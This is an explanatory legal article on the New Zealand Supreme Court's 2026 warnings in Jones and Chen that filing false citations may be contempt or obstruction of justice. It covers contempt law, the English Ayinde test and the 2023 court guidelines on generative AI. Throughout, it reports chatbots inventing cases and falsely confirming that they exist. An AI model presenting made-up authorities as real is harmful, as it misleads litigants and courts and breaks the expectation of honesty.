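# New Zealand's Supreme Court and false AI citations: the contempt warning and how to comply with it

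## The Supreme Court's warnings of February and May 2026

In 2026 the Supreme Court of New Zealand, the country's highest court, warned twice that relying on false citations in court documents may, in serious cases, be contempt of court or obstruction of justice. Contempt of court is conduct that interferes with the administration of justice and that a court may punish. A citation is false if the case does not exist, if the case name is paired with the wrong reference, or if a real case does not say what is attributed to it. Chatbots and other generative AI systems can make all three errors, and in both cases the judges thought an AI application had produced the false citations. The Court made the person who files a document answerable for every citation in it, but did not forbid the use of AI in preparing a case.

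The Supreme Court of New Zealand gave its first warning on 11 February 2026, in *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei* (2026), and its second on 1 May 2026, in *Chen v Goodmore Investments (NZ) Ltd* (2026). People often date the warnings to June, probably because some of the coverage came much later. The law firm Jackson Russell covered *Jones* within three weeks, in *Use of artificial intelligence for legal assistance* (2026). The radio station Newstalk ZB reported the warnings on 26 May, in *Expert issues warning as more people utilise AI in court* (2026), and the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts still called *Jones* "recent" on 8 June, in *Supreme Court issues warning on AI use* (2026).

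Two days later, the trade-press article *Bell Gully Bought Harvey Firm-Wide*, published by LawFuel, linked *Jones* to a decision by Bell Gully, a large commercial law firm, to give all its lawyers a legal AI tool named Harvey. According to its headline, the Supreme Court had "just" made the purchase look prescient, although *Jones* was by then four months old. Bell Gully had announced its agreement on 23 July 2025, more than six months before *Jones*, so the firm cannot have been responding to the Court.

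| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2023 | The judiciary issues its guidelines on generative AI in courts and tribunals (the 2023 Guidelines), in versions for judges, lawyers and non-lawyers |
| 23 July 2025 | Bell Gully announces its firm-wide Harvey agreement |
| 11 February 2026 | *Jones*: first warning |
| 1 May 2026 | *Chen*: second warning, with a new mention of costs sanctions |
| 8 May 2026 | The Court refuses Ms Chen's first request to reopen its judgment |
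| 26 May 2026 | The Court refuses her second request |
| 10 June 2026 | LawFuel joins *Jones* to the Bell Gully story |

### Courts, authorities and invented cases

Most New Zealand cases start in the District Court or the High Court. The Family Court is a specialist division of the District Court. The High Court hears the larger civil claims and the most serious criminal charges. It also conducts judicial review, in which a judge examines whether an official or a lower court acted lawfully. The Court of Appeal is above the High Court, and the Supreme Court is above both.

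Anyone who wants to appeal to the Supreme Court first needs the Court's permission, called leave. Under section 74 of the Senior Courts Act 2016, the judges may give leave only if they are satisfied that hearing the appeal is necessary in the interests of justice. A case can meet that test if it raises a matter of general or public importance or of general commercial significance, or if a substantial miscarriage of justice may have occurred. An ordinary complaint that the lower court got the facts wrong is rarely enough. Mr Jones and Ms Chen were both applying for leave when the judges looked at their citations. The same three judges, Ellen France, Kós and Miller, sat on both cases.

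An authority is a case, statute or text that a party cites to a court to support a proposition of law. Authorities matter because past judgments are a source of law in New Zealand. A lower court must follow what a higher court has decided, so a litigant who can cite a higher court's answer to the same question is much closer to winning. Judges rely on the parties to present these cases, and each side reads and responds to the cases the other cites. An invented case wastes the time of everyone who looks for it, and if nobody looks, the court may apply a rule that no court ever made.

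Lawyers find a judgment by its neutral citation, a reference that the court assigns and that stays the same whoever publishes the judgment. The citation for *Jones* is [2026] NZSC 1, which gives the year, the code for the Supreme Court and a running number. The codes for the Court of Appeal and the High Court are NZCA and NZHC. An older style of citation refers to a printed page. For example, [1997] 2 NZLR 214 is page 214 of the second volume of the *New Zealand Law Reports* for 1997. One wrong digit in either style leads to a different case or to nothing. People made such mistakes long before chatbots and still do. The New Zealand Law Society's *Courts roundup 12 February*, a summary of new decisions for the profession, cites *Jones* as [2025] NZSC 1, which has the wrong year.

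A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a program that engineers have trained on a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Legal citations are very easy to predict because they follow a pattern: a surname, a "v", another surname, a year in brackets, a court code, and a number of one to four digits. A model can fill in every part plausibly with no information about any particular case, and it cannot check the result unless someone has connected it to a search tool or a case database. False output that an AI system presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

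Courts number their judgments in sequence, so the number in an invented citation will often belong to a real decision about something else. One of the non-existent cases in *Chen* carried the number of a genuine Supreme Court judgment from 2023. A quick glance at a list of citations will not catch this, because the number itself is real.

Rainey Collins' *Supreme Court threatens criminal charges for misuse of AI*, a law firm's note for the public, attributes invented New Zealand cases partly to chatbots' limited access to the country's court databases. The firm also notes that self-represented litigants are less equipped than lawyers to spot the mistakes. The fluency of the text, which Jackson Russell treats as part of the danger, makes them harder to notice because a chatbot's bad arguments read much like its good ones.

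### *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei*

The Court used the pseudonyms "John Jones" and "Sophie Smith" because the law restricts what anyone may publish about Family Court proceedings. During a long dispute over the care of a child, Mr Jones asked the Family Court at Whangārei for a "safety hearing", a screening exercise in which the Family Court works out whether a parent can safely have unsupervised access to a child. No statute provides for such a hearing. The Family Court refused the request on 27 May 2024.

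The High Court then refused Mr Jones's application for judicial review. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal on 16 July 2025 and, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Supreme Court stresses serious implications of AI misuse in family law case*, refused on 17 October to recall that judgment (withdraw and reconsider it). Mr Jones had wanted his safety hearing held before Ms Smith's application for a protection order was heard. Both courts thought the protection application had to come first because its outcome would inform any decision about unsupervised access.

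By the time Mr Jones reached the Supreme Court, his main complaint had changed to the Court of Appeal's refusal to let a "McKenzie friend" sit beside him at its hearing. A McKenzie friend sits with a self-represented litigant to manage documents and take notes in silence. The Court of Appeal had let the helper take notes from the public gallery but not from the bar table. The three Supreme Court judges accepted that refusing someone a McKenzie friend could, in the right case, raise a question of public importance. But they considered the underlying appeal so weak that a helper sitting closer "could not have made a difference to the outcome". They excused Mr Jones's modest delay in filing and refused leave to appeal against both Court of Appeal judgments.

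In paragraph 7, under a separate heading on the use of AI to write submissions, the judges found that Mr Jones had cited a number of authorities that "appear to have been hallucinated" by an AI application. In a footnote, they gave three examples of real case names with wrong references, and noted that he had also cited four other genuine cases for propositions not found in them. They did not name the application or record whether Mr Jones admitted using one.

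The judges wrote that misusing AI in litigation has serious implications for the administration of justice and for public confidence in it, citing Dame Victoria Sharp, who had made the same point in *Ayinde*, a 2025 English High Court decision. They then said that "persons filing submissions" must make sure that every authority is "genuine and correctly cited". This duty applies equally to lawyers and to people representing themselves.

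The rule was not new either. The judges quoted the 2023 Guidelines for non-lawyers, which make litigants responsible for the accuracy of everything they give the court and require them to check whatever a chatbot supplies before they use it. They also cited two earlier New Zealand decisions, one from the Employment Relations Authority and one from the Court of Appeal, *Wikeley v Kea Investments* (2024). Damien Charlotin's public database of such cases lists *Wikeley* as a self-represented litigant's use of fabricated case law, and the only outcome in the entry is a reference to the guidance on AI. The Supreme Court's tone fifteen months later was much sharper.

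The paragraph ends with the warning that relying on false citations, including unchecked AI output, "may in serious cases amount to obstruction of justice or contempt of court". A footnote refers to *Ayinde* and to provisions of the Crimes Act 1961 and the Contempt of Court Act 2019.

That sentence is qualified by "may" and "in serious cases", and the judges did not explain what would make a case serious: the number of false citations, what the person knew, the harm done, or some mixture. They did not call Mr Jones's conduct serious. The title of Rainey Collins' note refers to a threat of criminal charges, which goes further than the Court did. The judges identified provisions that might apply in future, but they did not threaten anyone in the case. The warning is, however, broader than coverage of it suggests. It applies to false citations generally, with AI output as an example, so it would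 also cover a litigant who made up a case without using any software.

The Court ordered Mr Jones to pay Ms Smith $500 in costs, a contribution to her legal expenses. The judges' stated reason was that she had filed submissions, and they did not describe the order as a fine for the invented cases. The Family Court, which was also a respondent but took no part, received nothing.

### *Chen v Goodmore Investments*

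Eleven weeks later the same judges considered a commercial dispute. Liyun Chen had borrowed against a portfolio of properties, both personally and through a family trust and two companies. Goodmore Investments, which finances construction and property development, made a twelve-month, interest-only loan in January 2021. The borrowers defaulted, and in June 2023 Goodmore accepted $2.15 million for one of the properties, a sale Ms Chen had tried to stop. A second financier, Tawa Trade Finance, made two loans in 2022. These also expired unpaid, and Tawa sold two properties at auction.

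Ms Chen and her companies argued that the lenders had behaved oppressively under the consumer credit legislation, and that Goodmore had breached its duty to get the best price. Each lender won summary judgment, which a court grants without a full trial when the other side has no tenable case. The Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals, mainly because the loans were commercial and so fell outside the enhanced protections for consumers. It also refused to halt enforcement while Ms Chen sought leave to appeal to the Supreme Court, so she made four applications for leave. In the Supreme Court, she also alleged for the first time that the estate agency had dealt with itself in one of the sales and that Tawa had not been registered as a financial service provider.

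The judges rejected all of these arguments. They thought the proposed appeals raised "essentially factual questions" and had no realistic prospect of success. No evidence supported the claims about the estate agency. Tawa's registration was irrelevant, because an unregistered lender would lose only the power to enforce consumer credit contracts, and these were not consumer credit contracts.

The judges did not turn to Ms Chen's authorities until paragraph 16. They wrote that many "are irrelevant or do not exist", and that in either case they appeared to be the product of a generative AI application. They repeated two sentences from *Jones*, on the serious implications of misusing AI and the duty to cite genuine authorities. Paragraph 17 restates the warning about obstruction and contempt and adds a point not in *Jones*, that some cases of this kind "may call for costs sanctions". Here the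 Court cited two English decisions, *Ayinde* again and *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*.

A costs sanction marks disapproval of how a party has run the case, unlike the routine order against the loser of an application. A court can impose one without proof of contempt or a crime, so it may be the more realistic of the two threats for ordinary litigants. The judges declined to impose one "in all the circumstances of this case", but did not list those circumstances. They did order Ms Chen to pay $2,500 to each of the two lenders, who had both instructed counsel. Since the judges had declined to impose a sanction, that $5,000 is best read as a routine costs order.

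Ms Chen asked the Supreme Court to recall its judgment. She said that she was not a lawyer, that the lawyer she wanted had been overseas when she prepared her application, and that she had used the hallucinated authorities in good faith. She therefore accepted that AI had produced the cases, a point left uncertain in *Jones*. In its recall judgment of 8 May 2026, *Chen v Goodmore Investments (New Zealand) Ltd* [2026] NZSC 54, the Court answered that "all this is beside the point". Nothing she had raised affected its reasons for refusing leave.

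She applied for recall a second time, and the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused in *Chen v Goodmore Investments (New Zealand) Ltd* [2026] NZSC 63, of 26 May. The judges did not mention AI. They told the Registrar to accept no more such applications from her in the proceeding and awarded Goodmore $1,200 because it had filed submissions, the same reason they had given in *Jones*. Tawa did not appear this time and received nothing. This pattern is good evidence that the $500 award in February was also routine.

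### How much weight the warnings carry

Lower courts must follow the reasoning a higher court needed to reach its result, but not remarks it made along the way (*obiter dicta*). The warnings in *Jones* (paragraph 7) and *Chen* (paragraphs 16 and 17) are *obiter dicta*, because every order would be the same without them. In the recall judgment of 8 May, the judges come close to confirming this. Ms Chen's explanation for the hallucinated authorities had no bearing on whether to reopen the case, but it would have had some if those authorities had been a reason for refusing leave.

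For the same reason, the phrase "beside the point" is not a ruling that good faith never counts. The judges were deciding whether to reopen a judgment that rested on other grounds. They did not need to decide whether an honest mistake could be contempt, or could spare a litigant a costs sanction.

Another reason for caution is that the judgments record no argument about contempt or obstruction, and the judges did not analyse what either would require. Both litigants represented themselves, and neither was charged or penalised for the citations. The Court has therefore never applied its warning to a set of facts, and a later court that wants to do so will have to decide what counts as "serious".

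The warnings should still be taken seriously. New Zealand's highest court said much the same thing twice in under three months, and a High Court judge faced with a page of invented cases is very unlikely to dismiss that. The duty to check citations does not depend on *Jones*, since the 2023 Guidelines already told non-lawyers to check chatbot output. But after the warnings, a litigant who files unchecked citations will find it harder to persuade a judge that the risk was little known.

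In *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei [2026] NZSC 1*, a note for the law firm Wotton Kearney, Antony Holden argues that the Court's remarks apply with even greater force to lawyers, whose duties of candour are already written into binding conduct rules. The Supreme Court did not address that point because it had only lay litigants before it, but his argument is persuasive. If the judges expect a parent with no legal training to confirm that a case exists, they will expect at least as much of a lawyer. The New Zealand Bar Association's *AI, Accuracy and Advocacy* passed the warning on to barristers as a reminder about their own work.

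No Supreme Court remark about AI later than the recall judgment of 8 May has come to light, but one may have been missed. The official list of judgments from the Courts of New Zealand reaches [2026] NZSC 70 by 29 May, with at least forty more decisions after that date. The remarks in *Jones* and *Chen* are each only a short paragraph about citations at the end of a leave judgment, and another like them would be easy to overlook.

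## When a false citation can amount to contempt or a crime

In the footnote to its warning in *Jones*, the Supreme Court cited the passage on sanctions in *Ayinde*, sections 116 and 117(e) of the Crimes Act 1961, and section 26(2) and (4) of the Contempt of Court Act 2019. In *Ayinde* and the case law on the Crimes Act, the filer's knowledge or belief matters more than the number of false citations. A person who files a document citing a case they know is invented risks both contempt proceedings and prosecution. A person who was only careless probably risks neither, although there is a respectable argument that checking nothing after a warning can be contempt.

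### The contempt power that survived the 2019 reform

Much of New Zealand's contempt law used to be common law, which judges develop case by case. In the *Contempt of Court Act 2019*, Parliament abolished six common law contempts (section 26(5)) and replaced each with a written rule.

| Abolished contempt | Replacement in the 2019 Act | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt in the face of the court (misbehaviour in front of the judge) | Disruptive behaviour, sections 10 and 11 | 3 months' imprisonment, a $10,000 fine or 200 hours' community work |
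| Publishing information that interferes with a fair trial | Section 7 | 6 months' imprisonment or a $25,000 fine |
| Jurors researching their case | Section 13 | $5,000 fine |
| Disclosing jury deliberations | Section 14 | 3 months' imprisonment or a $10,000 fine |
| Disobeying court orders | Section 16 | 6 months' imprisonment, a $25,000 fine or 200 hours' community work |
| Scandalising the court (attacks that undermine confidence in the judiciary) | False statements about a judge or court, section 22 | 6 months' imprisonment or a $25,000 fine |

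A false citation in written submissions does not clearly fit any of these. Section 16 could apply if a litigant knowingly ignored a judge's order, such as an order to attach a copy of every case cited. The general duty to cite genuine authorities, which the judges stated in *Jones*, is not such an order.

Section 22 is hard to apply to a false citation. An invented Court of Appeal judgment is literally a false statement about a court, and the Act's definition of "publish" includes sending something to any person. But the offence also requires a real risk of undermining public confidence in the judiciary's independence, integrity, impartiality or authority, which a made-up ruling on loan contracts is unlikely to create. A charge also requires the consent of the Solicitor-General, the senior government lawyer who oversees Crown prosecutions.

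The remaining power is in section 26(2), which preserves the courts' power to punish contempt "in any circumstances to which this Act does not apply". This includes the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, the powers it holds as a superior court without a statute granting them. The old case law defines what counts as contempt under this power. In *The Solicitor-General of New Zealand v Vincent Ross Siemer*, the applicant relied on an English judge's division of contempt into breaches of court orders and any other interference with the due administration of justice. A false citation would have to fall into the second category.

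The New Zealand Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law for the government, considered abolishing this open-ended power in *Reforming the Law of Contempt of Court* (2017). It saw the case for putting everything in a statute, because contempt can lead to prison and people should be able to find out in advance what is forbidden. But it decided against this because no drafter could list every way of interfering with justice, given the prospect of "unforeseen circumstances, especially with the advent of the digital age". Citations invented by chatbots are a fair example of such circumstances. The drawback of keeping the power is that no New Zealand statute sets out when a false citation becomes contempt.

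The Commission also explains that section 26(4) resolves doubt about the extent of the Supreme Court's contempt powers, which arose when Parliament repealed the provision expressly giving it the High Court's powers. The section gives the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal the same authority as the High Court over contempts outside the Act. The Supreme Court therefore holds the power its judges described in *Jones*.

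Under section 27(1), the High Court can imprison someone for at most six months when it uses its inherent jurisdiction in this way. The Commission had said the maximum under the old law was two years. Section 27(1) mentions only the High Court, but the other two courts have "the same authority", so the natural reading is that the cap applies to them too.

A contempt case combines civil and criminal procedure. It starts with an originating application under Part 19 of the High Court Rules, as the University of Otago's *Overseas non parties and contempt* (2025) notes, rather than a police charge. According to the New Zealand Law Commission, the evidence is mostly written and cross-examination is limited, but the judge must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. A person found in contempt can be sent to prison but does not get a criminal record.

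### Could it be "disruptive behaviour"?

Under section 26(1), a court has no inherent power to punish conduct that the Act already allows it to punish. If filing an invented case were disruptive behaviour, the maximum would be three months and the court could not use its section 26(2) power.

Section 10 applies to a person who is "wilfully disrupting the proceedings of a court". On a broad reading, "proceedings" means the whole case from first filing to judgment, and anyone who deliberately makes the judge and the other side search for a precedent that does not exist has disrupted it.

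The rest of the procedure makes that reading hard to accept. The judge may exclude the person from the sitting or have them detained until the court rises for the day. A detained person must have a reasonable chance to get a lawyer and to apologise. The judge must review the matter before the court rises and, if further punishment seems necessary, set it down to be decided within seven days. Parliament plainly had courtroom outbursts in mind, and none of these steps makes sense for a document that a judge first opens weeks after filing. The judges in *Jones* did not cite section 10.

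Section 10 also covers wilful disobedience of a judge's direction during a hearing. If a judge tells a litigant to stop relying on a case that does not exist, and the litigant carries on without lawful excuse, this could be disruptive behaviour. The original filing would still fall outside the section.

### False citations in tribunals

Many disputes never reach a court with inherent jurisdiction. The Employment Relations Authority, for example, investigates workplace disputes. Schedule 2 of the Contempt of Court Act 2019 lets the Authority deal with disruptive behaviour and enforce its orders, but gives the Human Rights Review Tribunal only the first of these powers. Neither body has a general power to punish other interference with justice.

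Under section 26(3), if a court, tribunal or inquiry set up under a statute lacks authority to punish a contempt, the High Court may punish it as if it were a contempt of the High Court. A person who knowingly files an invented case in the Employment Relations Authority could therefore face contempt proceedings in the High Court.

There is a small doubt about whether section 26(3) covers false citations, because it refers to how the High Court may punish contempts "under this Act", and the power to punish a false citation lies outside the Act's own list. Another part of Schedule 2 largely removes that doubt. It amends the Inquiries Act 2013 to refer to the High Court's inherent jurisdiction to punish contempt of an inquiry "as described in section 26(3)", which would make little sense if section 26(3) covered only the contempts in the table.

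The District Court may need the same help. It has no inherent jurisdiction, and the New Zealand Law Commission thought the court's implied powers did not cover contempts committed away from court.

### Obstructing justice under the Crimes Act

The phrase "obstruction of justice" in *Jones* refers to two provisions of the *Crimes Act 1961*, as New Zealand has no offence by that name. Each provision has a maximum sentence of seven years' imprisonment, compared with six months for contempt under the inherent jurisdiction.

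Section 116 makes it an offence to conspire to "obstruct, prevent, pervert, or defeat the course of justice". Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so a litigant working alone cannot commit it. A litigant cannot conspire with a chatbot either, because a chatbot is not a person in law and cannot agree to commit a crime. The section could apply if two co-defendants, or a client and an adviser, agreed to put forward a case they knew was invented. It is hard to see how it could have applied to Mr Jones, and the judges probably cited it for completeness.

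The relevant provision for a person acting alone is section 117(e). Section 117 is mostly about bribing or threatening witnesses and jurors, but paragraph (e) extends it to anyone who "wilfully attempts in any other way" to obstruct or defeat the course of justice. Both sections also cover justice in an overseas jurisdiction, so they could apply to a New Zealander who files an invented case in Sydney.

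*Wilfully attempting to obstruct the course of justice*, a set of model jury questions from Courts of New Zealand, sets out what the prosecution must prove, using the example of a man who asks someone to delete surveillance footage. The jury must be sure that he made the request, believed court proceedings would or might follow, and intended to prevent a court from doing justice. The document defines preventing a court from doing justice as conduct that tends to harm the fair and effective running of existing or expected proceedings.

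The attempt does not have to succeed. In *McGirr v R* (2021), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand upheld the conviction of a man who had hidden the clothes of a woman who died at his home. The trial judge had told the jury that hiding the clothes needed only to have a tendency to hinder the police investigation. By the same logic, a litigant who knowingly files an invented case can still be guilty even if the judge quickly spots it.

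Parliament worded the offence broadly, and courts have read it broadly. In *Henderson v R* (2025), a man on parole had handed over a false urine sample for a drug test. His lawyer complained of "significant over-criminalisation". The Crown replied that the offence was deliberately broad, to catch the many ways people try to pervert justice, and that the mental element limited its scope. The Supreme Court of New Zealand refused leave to appeal because the link to a course of justice was clear on the facts, so it did not have to decide how far the offence extends.

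For false citations, the Crown's point about the mental element matters most. Obviously, submissions filed in a live case concern the course of justice and an invented precedent tends to mislead, so liability depends almost entirely on intention.

Falsehoods in a court case can lead to prosecution. A District Court of New Zealand (2022) decision concerns a man accused of stealing petrol who falsely told his lawyer that he had repaid the money. The lawyer passed this on to the court in good faith, and the man was then charged under section 117(e). A client who gives invented cases to an unsuspecting lawyer would be in much the same position.

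Perjury is a poorer fit because legal submissions are argument, not evidence. Section 108 requires a witness to make a false assertion as part of evidence on oath, knowing it to be false. But a litigant who swears a false affidavit about where the citations came from could commit perjury, even if the original filing was an honest mistake.

### *Ayinde*: the English test

The only authority the Supreme Court cited on when a false citation is contempt is the English High Court's decision in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which New Zealand judges do not have to follow. In that decision, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson considered whether lawyers in two unrelated cases had broken their duties to the court.

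In the first case, Sarah Forey, a barrister in her training year, drafted a claim that a London council should have given a homeless man temporary accommodation. She cited five cases that did not exist. The reference she gave for one belonged to a real decision about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council was required to provide accommodation during a review, although under the statute it only "may" do so.

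The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked for copies. A month later, the law centre that had instructed Ms Forey sent him a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". Mr Justice Ritchie, who heard the council's application for costs, ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. He found that she had included the cases "not caring whether they existed or not". She denied using AI for her research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in internet search results without realising what they were.

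The second case was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank and another company. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done legal research with publicly available AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the application.

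The judges listed the court's powers over lawyers who break their duties:

- public criticism in a judgment
- an order for costs, or a "wasted costs" order that makes lawyers pay for expense their own conduct has caused
- striking out the case, which ends it without a trial
- referral to the lawyer's regulator
- contempt proceedings
- referral to the police

The sanction depends on facts such as how the false material came to be filed, whether the lawyer explained it promptly and truthfully, what the lawyer did to limit the damage, and how much time and money others lost. The judges thought criticism alone would rarely be enough and referral to a regulator would usually be appropriate. Negligence can be enough for a wasted costs order. They reserved referral to the police for the "most egregious cases", where someone deliberately files false material intending to interfere with justice. Long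 before generative AI, a barrister went to prison for twelve months for causing another person to put a fake authority before a court.

For contempt, which falls between these extremes, the filer must intend the court to treat the material as genuine, and must either know that it is false or lack "an honest belief that it is true". "Mere negligence" is not enough. The second alternative covers a person who has no idea whether a case exists and does not care, because that person has no honest belief that it is real.

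Applying this test, the High Court of Justice found that Mr Hussain had not realised the citations were false, because nobody trying to deceive Mrs Justice Dias would have invented one of her own decisions. The threshold for contempt proceedings was not met. The court found no basis to suspect Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre, of deliberately misleading it, although his response to the council's letters was inadequate. It also accepted that Mr Al-Haroun, the lay client, had not meant to mislead anyone, but its inquiry was about the lawyers.

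Ms Forey was the exception. The judges thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and then lied about it in a signed witness statement. Either would be contempt, so the threshold was met.

The judges still decided not to start contempt proceedings against her. Some of the factual questions were too difficult for a summary procedure, and proceedings against her alone could not deal with possible failures by the people who trained and supervised her. She was very junior, was working in difficult circumstances, and had already faced public criticism and a referral to her regulator. The judges' main aim was to make sure lawyers understood the consequences of unchecked AI research. They added that their leniency was "not a precedent".

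The decision also gives a reason not to expect many contempt cases. An appendix describes *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, in which two people representing themselves relied on a summary of a non-existent Court of Appeal decision. Mr Justice Kerr decided, "somewhat reluctantly", not to summon them for contempt. He doubted that any judge could be sure, to the criminal standard, that the pair knew the summary was fake, and nobody could force them to say who had supplied it. New Zealand also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the same difficulty would arise there.

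### Four people file the same invented case

Suppose four people without lawyers are each defending a debt claim in the High Court, and all four cite the same nonexistent Court of Appeal decision.

Anna made the case up, so she knows it is false, and she wants the judge to rely on it. That is contempt under the *Ayinde* test and very probably an offence under section 117(e). She might say that she thought she deserved to win and only wanted some authority for a sound argument. Ms Forey made a similar argument when she compared her citations to a mislabelled tin with the right product inside, and the judges said this "entirely misses the point". Anna has tried to make a judge decide her case on a rule that no court ever made. Her best protection is that she can blame a chatbot, and proving that she is lying may be difficult unless her drafts or messages show it.

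Ben got the case from a chatbot. He searched for it, found nothing and began to suspect that it was invented, but cited it to the court because he had no better argument. If he no longer believed the case was real, he meets the *Ayinde* test for contempt even if he did not know for certain that it was false. An offence under section 117(e) is harder to prove because a jury would have to be sure that he intended to prevent the court from doing justice, not just that he risked doing so. His failed search followed by a confident citation would still be damaging evidence.

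Dev did check the case, but badly. He typed the case number into a search engine, saw that the Court of Appeal had issued a judgment with that number and did not notice that the parties' names were different. He was negligent, but he honestly believes the case exists, so under *Ayinde* he is not in contempt. It would not be attempted obstruction of justice either. The same applies if Dev asked the chatbot whether the case was real and believed its reply, because his belief would be honest even though the check is close to worthless.

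Carla's case is the difficult one, because she copied the chatbot's answer into her submissions without looking anything up. Section 117(e) does not apply unless she intended to interfere with justice. It is much less clear whether she could be in contempt, and her situation may be the most common of the four in practice.

### Is it contempt to file without checking?

The argument that carelessness cannot be contempt starts with *Ayinde*. The judges in *Jones* cited paragraphs 23 to 28 of that decision, which include the statement that negligence is not enough. That would be an odd passage to cite if they wanted a stricter rule for New Zealand. Mr Hussain's case is also very similar to Carla's. He checked none of his client's authorities, despite his professional duty as a solicitor to do so, and the English judges held that his conduct did not reach the threshold.

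Contempt can lead to imprisonment, and nobody in New Zealand has defined this form of contempt in advance. The New Zealand Law Commission objected to that combination when it argued for clearer law. A court that wants to deter careless filing can order costs instead, an option the Supreme Court mentioned in *Chen*.

The opposing argument relies on the wording of the Supreme Court's warning, which refers to false citations "including the unverified outputs of AI applications". If contempt always required knowing that a citation was false, it would be strange for the Court to single out unverified output, because a person who has not verified a citation usually does not know whether it is false.

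The history of contempt gives this argument some support. Before 2019, a person could be guilty of scandalising the court without intending to lower its authority, and prejudicing a fair trial was a strict liability contempt, so the prosecution did not have to prove fault. Parliament abolished both, but not all the provisions it enacted instead require knowledge. A juror who researches the case is liable if they "ought reasonably to have known" that the information might be relevant, and section 22 uses a similar test for false statements about judges. New Zealand law has therefore never had one mental element for all contempts, and a court could in theory adopt a lower one for false citations.

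A more modest version of the argument is consistent with *Ayinde*. The judge might have told Carla at an earlier hearing that two of her cases did not exist, and explained that chatbots invent them. If she then files new submissions from the same chatbot without opening any of the cases, she can hardly say that she trusted it. The obvious inference is that she did not care whether the cases were real, and so had no honest belief that they were.

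This last version is the most convincing. On this approach, Carla's failure to check is evidence of her state of mind, not a contempt in itself. The weight of that evidence depends on the warning she received. A direct warning from the judge, or a letter from the other side listing the missing cases, would make it strong evidence. The publication of *Jones* would add much less against someone who had never heard of it. Mr Amadigwe's case suggests some caution even about direct warnings. He had received clear letters about the invented cases but mistook the problem for minor citation errors, and he faced no contempt proceedings.

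It also means a filer's position can change after filing. If the other side shows Dev that the case he cited does not exist and he still relies on it at the hearing, he can no longer claim an honest mistake. The same applies to Ms Chen's claim of good faith, which the Supreme Court of New Zealand did not examine. If true, it would be a good answer to an allegation of contempt under *Ayinde*, but she could not use it again for the same citations.

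## What lawyers and self-represented litigants must do before filing

Anyone who files a document in a New Zealand court must first check everything in it that came from a chatbot, including every citation. They must also keep confidential material out of the chatbot. They do not have to sign anything to confirm that their citations are real, or disclose that they used AI unless the court asks. These rules come from the 2023 Guidelines and apply to both lawyers and lay people, but a lawyer who ignores them also risks professional discipline under the Conduct Rules. Several Australian courts and the Irish High Court now have stricter rules.

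### The duties in the 2023 Guidelines

In late April 2023 the Chief Justice, Dame Helen Winkelmann, set up a judicial advisory group on AI under Justice Paul Radich of the High Court. New Zealand law librarians were getting more and more requests from lawyers for cases that did not exist. The group asked more than 400 interested parties for comments on its draft guidelines, according to the judiciary's media release, *Judiciary publishes guidelines for use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). The final guidelines apply in every court, the Waitangi Tribunal (a permanent commission of inquiry) and 28 other tribunals and authorities, so a tenant in the Tenancy Tribunal has the same duties as an appellant in the Supreme Court.

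Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023) has separate versions for lawyers and non-lawyers. In the lawyers' version, the first duty is to understand the tool and its limits, for instance that even a well-worded question can get a wrong answer. The non-lawyers' version adds a list of things a chatbot cannot do, such as predict the outcome of a case.

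The next duty is to keep private material out of the chatbot, because some chatbots store what users enter and could repeat it to other people. Users should generally enter only information that is already public, and should never enter anything private, confidential, legally privileged (such as a lawyer's advice to a client) or covered by a court's suppression order.

Taken literally, this rule would stop most self-represented litigants from getting any help with their own case. The non-lawyers' version suggests using a chatbot to organise the facts more clearly, but the facts of a loan default or a dispute over a child are rarely in the public domain. The sensible way to follow both passages is to describe the problem without names or other identifying details. Family Court litigants need to be particularly careful, because a father who, before filing anything, pastes the judgment in his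 case into a public chatbot and asks for grounds of appeal could breach a statutory ban on publication.

The next duty, which the Supreme Court quoted in *Jones*, is to check the chatbot's output. Chatbots may make up cases, quotations, statutes and textbooks, get facts wrong, or rely on overseas law that does not apply in New Zealand, and the duty covers all of these errors. Both versions also warn that a chatbot may confirm that something is true when it is not.

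A shorter passage explains that chatbots reproduce the biases of their training data, which comes mostly from the internet, and generally do not account for New Zealand's cultural context or Māori and Pasifika values and practices.

Finally, a person must disclose their use of a chatbot if a court or tribunal asks, but need not volunteer it. The advisory group reasoned that checking for accuracy should already have dealt with the main risks. Lawyers should also turn off a chatbot's chat history where they can, but that history would be the best record of what they did. A lawyer who might have to answer a judge's questions should therefore keep a separate note of which tool they used, what they used it for and how they checked its output.

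| | Lawyers | Non-lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Who the version covers | Lawyers representing clients | Self-represented litigants, McKenzie friends, lay advocates and employment advocates |
| Relying on a chatbot | Allowed if a qualified person checks the output | Not as the "sole or main source of legal information" |
| Private material | Generally nothing outside the public domain; turn off chat history | Same general rule, with no mention of chat history |
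| After a leak | Take the usual steps for an accidental disclosure, such as contacting the registry (the court office) about a breached suppression order | Contact the registry as soon as possible |
| Checking | "An appropriately qualified person" should check everything | The litigant must check, with a lawyer's help if possible |
| Bias | Consider it | Consider it |
| Telling the court about AI use | Only if asked | Only if asked |
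| Consequences mentioned | A complaint to the Law Society | None |

A law firm always has someone qualified to check citations, but many people represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer. The non-lawyers' version refers them to free resources from the Ministry of Justice, Citizens Advice Bureau, Community Law and the Law Society. It does not explain how to find a judgment and compare it with a citation, which is the skill they most need.

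### What the Conduct Rules add for lawyers

The Guidelines apply lawyers' existing professional duties to the use of chatbots and do not create new ones. The New Zealand Law Society, which regulates the profession, links particular failures to particular rules in *Lawyers are responsible for the contents of court documents*.

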